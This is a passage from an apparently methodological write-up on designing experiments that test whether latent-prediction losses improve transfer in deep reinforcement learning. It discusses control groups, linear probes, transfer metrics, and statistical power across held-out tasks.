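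Another control shuffles the future targets, so that the predictor is trained to match the latent from a randomly chosen moment instead of the next one. The target then contains no information about the effects of actions, so any remaining benefit would have to be a side effect of the additional training. But a predictor can soon learn to output the average latent whatever its input, after which it passes almost no gradient to the encoder. Shuffling could therefore miss some side effects of a loss that keeps training the encoder.

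In a more demanding control, agents learn to predict random features of the true next observation. Echchahed and Castro describe a related method that improves an agent's latents even when the main reinforcement learning loss does not train the encoder. If the control agents transferred as well as agents trained with latent prediction, predicting the future would be useful, but using the agent's own latents as the target would have no special value.

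Researchers also need to separate the effect of prediction from that of any loss term that prevents collapse. Fang and Stachenfeld did this on their original grid task by comparing their full loss with only the term that pushes random latents apart. The full loss helped agents learn faster and work with smaller latents, but that term alone did not. The advantage of prediction disappeared as they made the effects of actions more random.

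Adding a group trained with a contrastive, reconstruction or inverse-dynamics loss would show whether latent prediction is better than other ways of learning from the same experience. All groups should receive the same random changes to their images. In Wang and colleagues' maze, the contrastive method ATC included random image shifts, and ReLU encoders trained with the shifts alone transferred about as well as those trained with ATC.

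A control with a frozen random encoder measures how much a new actor and critic can achieve without trained latents, and one with no encoder tests whether a smaller network would learn just as fast. Neither control was competitive in the maze, but the encoder-free version of MR.Q matched Newt on training tasks, so both are worth running when observations are numerical.

Pretraining data can also differ between groups, because an agent that learns faster visits more useful states. Training every group on the same recordings, as Kim and colleagues did, removes this difference. The recordings must be varied, or the test will mostly measure how well each loss works on narrow data.

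The remaining control tests which parts of the agent produce the benefit. One version of the test should transfer the whole agent, and another only the encoder, with a new actor, critic and predictor. Wang and colleagues question whether an agent has learned a representation at all if it needs its old value function or further encoder training to beat the from-scratch control. This is a strict standard, and SGI did best when its encoder kept learning slowly, so results with both frozen and trainable encoders are informative.

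The new critic should also be nonlinear, because a linear one could miss useful information in the latents. When Wang and colleagues used linear value functions, none of their pretrained encoders outperformed training from scratch.

### Tests for shared structure

Extra transfer would show that pretraining with the loss gave the agent something useful, but the encoder might still represent different tasks in different ways. Researchers can test this by training a probe on some tasks and using it, unchanged, on others.

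For example, a linear probe could learn to read Walker's forward speed from the latents of the "stand" and "walk" tasks, and then try to read it in "run". Its accuracy is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}$$

where $y_i$ is the true speed, $\hat y_i$ is the probe's estimate and $\bar y$ is the average speed. A perfect probe scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. If the probe scored 0.95 on its training tasks and 0.90 on "run", the encoder would probably represent speed in much the same way in all three. If it scored near 0 on "run" but a new probe trained there scored 0.95, the encoder would use a separate code for that task.

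Two details can distort the result. Numerical observations may already contain speed, which even a random encoder could pass on, so images give a better test. A task embedding might also shift all of a task's latents by a constant, which would make the probe fail even if the encoding were otherwise the same. Giving the probe a new constant for each task corrects for this.

*Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* compares the latents of states that play the same role within a task, such as mirror-image positions in a symmetrical maze. DQN gave these equivalent states similar latents, while PPO gave similar latents to states with the same best action. The two categories overlap, since 62% of the equivalent pairs also had the same best action. A third agent, which learned values as DQN does but collected data as PPO does, had latents like DQN's, so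 the learning objective seems to explain the difference.

DQN also transferred better than PPO between three Atari games, but the paper describes the link between DQN's latents and its better transfer as a correlation. A causal test would add a loss to PPO that makes the latents of equivalent states more alike, and then measure transfer. The four-group test is also causal, because researchers change the loss themselves and measure its effect on both the probes and the held-out scores.

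Removing related training tasks tests where the transfer comes from. To study Walker Run, researchers could pretrain one agent on the full suite, one without Walker Walk, and one without any Walker tasks, replacing the missing experience with data from other tasks. If the benefit of latent prediction disappeared only when all the Walker tasks were removed, the benefit would depend on experience with the Walker body. The result would not show whether the agent had learned the body's physics or useful movements, because removing the tasks takes away both. Transferring only the encoder would help distinguish these two explanations.

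Increasing the number of training tasks also tests for shared structure, provided that the total amount of data stays fixed. With 10 million steps, an agent could practise 10 tasks for a million steps each or 200 tasks for 50,000 each. If latent prediction captures structure that many tasks share, its advantage on held-out tasks should grow with the number of training tasks. If the advantage didn't grow, the result would be harder to interpret, because 50,000 steps may be too few to learn any task well. Larger suites are also more likely to include a task that closely resembles a held-out one. Researchers can reduce this problem by keeping the closest training task the same in every suite.

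The held-out tasks should differ from the training tasks in controlled ways. Kim and colleagues' test sets go from familiar to very different games, but several things change at once between them. With a simulated body, researchers can change one thing at a time:

| Change | Example | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Walker trained to stand and walk, then tested on flipping | Body, physics and appearance |
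| Dynamics | Walker on a more slippery floor | Body, reward and appearance |
| Body | Walker with an additional leg joint | Floor, gravity and type of reward |
| Appearance | Walker in new colours | Body, physics and reward |

The theory predicts that latent prediction will help most with new rewards. Testing several levels of each change would show how quickly the benefit falls as tasks become less familiar. But the sizes of different kinds of change have no common unit. If an encoder's score falls less with new colours than with new physics, researchers cannot conclude that it transfers better to new colours, because the colour change may have been smaller.

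For new goals, Wang and colleagues measured distance using the states that an agent tends to visit from each location, so two places on opposite sides of a wall can be far apart even if they are close on the map. MACR retrieves old task embeddings by their prediction error. This method could also rank tasks, but it relies on the pretrained encoder, and a fair test needs distances that do not depend on the encoder under study.

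### Measuring transfer

Let h_P(t) and h_S(t) be the scores of the pretrained and from-scratch agents after t steps of training on the held-out task. Training ends at step T.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Initial gain | $h_P(0) - h_S(0)$ |
| Gain in area under the curve | $\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \big(h_P(t) - h_S(t)\big)\,dt$ |
| Steps saved in reaching a threshold τ | $t_S(\tau) - t_P(\tau)$, where $t(\tau)$ is the first step with $h(t) \ge \tau$ |
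| Final gain | $h_P(T) - h_S(T)$ |

*Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Taylor and Stone, 2009) recommends using several such measures, because one method can do better than another on some and worse on others. The initial gain doesn't measure learning on the new task, and the final gain doesn't measure how long that learning took. It can also be hard to tell whether an agent has finished improving, which makes the final gain hard to measure.

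The area under the learning curve depends on when training stops. Suppose one agent scores 0.80 from the start, while another scores 0 for N steps and 0.85 afterwards. Their areas after T steps are equal when 0.80T = 0.85(T − N), which gives T = 17N. The second agent has the larger area only if training runs longer than that.

*Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that the number of steps needed to reach a threshold can reflect either early generalisation or eventual mastery, depending on the threshold. This measure is also sensitive to noise, because one lucky evaluation can count as reaching the threshold. *Contextual Pre-planning on Reward Machine Abstractions for Enhanced Transfer* (2023) reduces this risk by averaging 50 episodes in each evaluation.

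In *Visual Transfer between Atari Games using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the number of epochs to reach the threshold and the total reward ranked two pretrained agents differently. One took 357 epochs and collected a total reward of 74,932, while the other took only 319 epochs but collected 65,376. Both did better than the agent trained from scratch, which took 435 epochs and collected 47,960. Neither pretrained agent had an initial gain, so the zero-shot score alone would not have shown the benefit of pretraining.

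Researchers also define "transfer ratio" differently. The 2018 paper divides the pretrained agent's total reward by the control's, which gives 1.56 for the agent with a total reward of 74,932. Taylor and Stone's formula divides the difference in area under the learning curve by the control's area, which would give 0.56. *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* instead compares final performance. Taylor and Stone add that giving every episode an extra point changes their ratio, even though the agents behave the same. Differences between normalised scores avoid that problem.

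None of these measures counts the steps used for pretraining. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) uses the term "weak transfer" when researchers ignore these steps and "strong transfer" when they count them. In the MR.Q test, 10 million pretraining steps were shared across 28 held-out tasks. That is about 357,000 steps per task, more than the 200,000 used to fine-tune on each. Pretraining steps matter when deciding whether pretraining is worthwhile, but they matter less for isolating the effect of latent prediction because both pretrained groups use them.

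The area under the learning curve is the best main measure for the frozen-encoder version of the test. Every agent starts with a random actor and critic, so a gain in initial performance would mean little. The area reflects both how fast an agent learns and the performance it reaches within a fixed budget.

### How many tasks and runs

Small numbers of runs can make an agent look better than it is. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) trained five types of agent 100 times on each of 26 Atari games and examined what smaller samples would have shown. With five runs per game, the 95% interval for SPR's advantage in median score over DrQ, which relies on altered images, ran from −0.09 to 0.18.

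Agarwal and colleagues recommend a stratified bootstrap, which repeatedly samples each task's runs with replacement and recalculates the average score. The middle 95% of these averages forms the confidence interval. The method worked well with ten runs per game, but the intervals were too narrow with three. When the intervals for two agents overlap, Agarwal and colleagues calculate an interval for the difference between them.

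This method resamples runs but keeps the tasks fixed, so it shows how much the result might change if researchers repeated the experiment on the same tasks. For a claim about other unseen tasks, the bootstrap should resample tasks as well as runs, which gives a wider interval that also reflects the choice of tasks. This is especially important for latent prediction, because in *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* the effect of the loss varied more between environments than that of any other component tested.

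Agarwal and colleagues also prefer the interquartile mean to the median because it gives narrower intervals. But the interquartile mean ignores extreme scores, so it could hide severe negative transfer on a few tasks. Researchers should therefore report the extra transfer D for every task alongside the average.

Suppose D has a standard deviation of 0.15 across tasks. The 95% interval for its average over n tasks is then approximately

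$$\bar D \pm 1.96 \times \frac{0.15}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With 28 tasks, this is about ±0.056. An average of 0.03 would have an interval from −0.026 to 0.086, so the test could not show whether latent prediction improved transfer.

A test has 80% power if it would detect a real effect of the stated size in 80% of repetitions. Detecting an effect of 0.03 with this reliability requires

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84) \times 0.15}{0.03}\right)^2 = 196$$

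tasks. With 28 tasks, the effect would have to be about 0.08.

Additional runs on each task help only up to a point. If each group has k runs per task and the scores of individual runs have standard deviation σ, then

$$\mathrm{SD}(D)^2 = \tau^2 + \frac{4\sigma^2}{k}$$

where τ is the true variation in D between tasks. The 4 appears because D combines four scores. If τ is 0.10, even unlimited runs would only lower the standard deviation from 0.15 to 0.10, and the test would still need about 87 tasks. Using the same random seeds in every group is unlikely to help much. Agarwal and colleagues repeated a set of Atari runs with identical seeds and found little correlation between the two sets of scores.

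The test also needs several independent pretraining runs, because an unusually good or bad checkpoint affects every held-out task. Suppose the average held-out scores of checkpoints trained the same way have a standard deviation of 0.02. With one checkpoint per group, this variation alone gives the comparison a standard error of about 0.028, as large as the error from having only 28 tasks. Testing the same checkpoints on more tasks would not reduce the error from checkpoint variation.

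Wang and colleagues' 865 scores for each method are similarly limited because they came from five encoders tested on 173 goals. Treating all 865 as independent makes the average look more certain than it is. Tasks with the same body can also produce similar results, so 196 variations on a few bodies would provide less evidence than 196 independent tasks.

A suite of 200 tasks could be large enough if researchers rotated the held-out tasks. They could divide the suite into five sets of 40 and pretrain five times, leaving out a different set each time, so that every task is held out once. Doing this with and without latent prediction would take ten pretraining runs. Three runs per task in each of the four groups would add 2,400 runs on held-out tasks.

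At 10 million steps per pretraining run and 200,000 per held-out run, the test would take 580 million steps, as many as 58 of MR.Q's multitask runs. Obando-Ceron and colleagues report that those runs took about 12 to 60 hours each, mostly on a single GPU. If every step took the same time, the test would need roughly 700 to 3,500 GPU-hours, not counting the additional controls. Five checkpoints per group might be too few if they varied as much as in the example above, so a small pilot should measure that variation first.

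### Results for and against transfer

Before running the test, researchers should state what each result would mean. For example, they might set 0.03 as the smallest extra transfer that matters and make the main comparison between frozen encoders pretrained with and without the latent-prediction loss.

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| The interval for extra transfer is above 0, and latent prediction beats reward prediction and shuffled targets | Latent prediction improves the encoder for new tasks |
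| The benefit appears only when the whole agent transfers | It depends on the actor, critic or world model |
| The benefit disappears between agents with equal training scores | The loss mainly helps agents learn the training tasks |
| Another self-supervised loss gives the same benefit | Learning about the environment helps, but latent prediction has no special advantage |
| The whole interval is below 0.03 | Latent prediction gives no worthwhile extra transfer on these tasks |
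| The whole interval is below 0 | Latent prediction makes the encoder less useful for new tasks |
| The interval includes both 0 and 0.03 | The test cannot decide |

Under the earlier assumptions, and ignoring variation between checkpoints, 196 tasks give an interval of about ±0.021. An average of 0 would then be evidence against an effect of 0.03. With 28 tasks, the same average would be consistent with either no effect or an effect of 0.03.

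Positive probe results would strengthen the case for a shared representation, but they could not replace better scores on held-out tasks. Researchers also should not pick the most favourable comparison after seeing the results. If latent prediction had no effect in any of 20 independent comparisons, there would still be a 64% chance that at least one 95% interval excluded zero.
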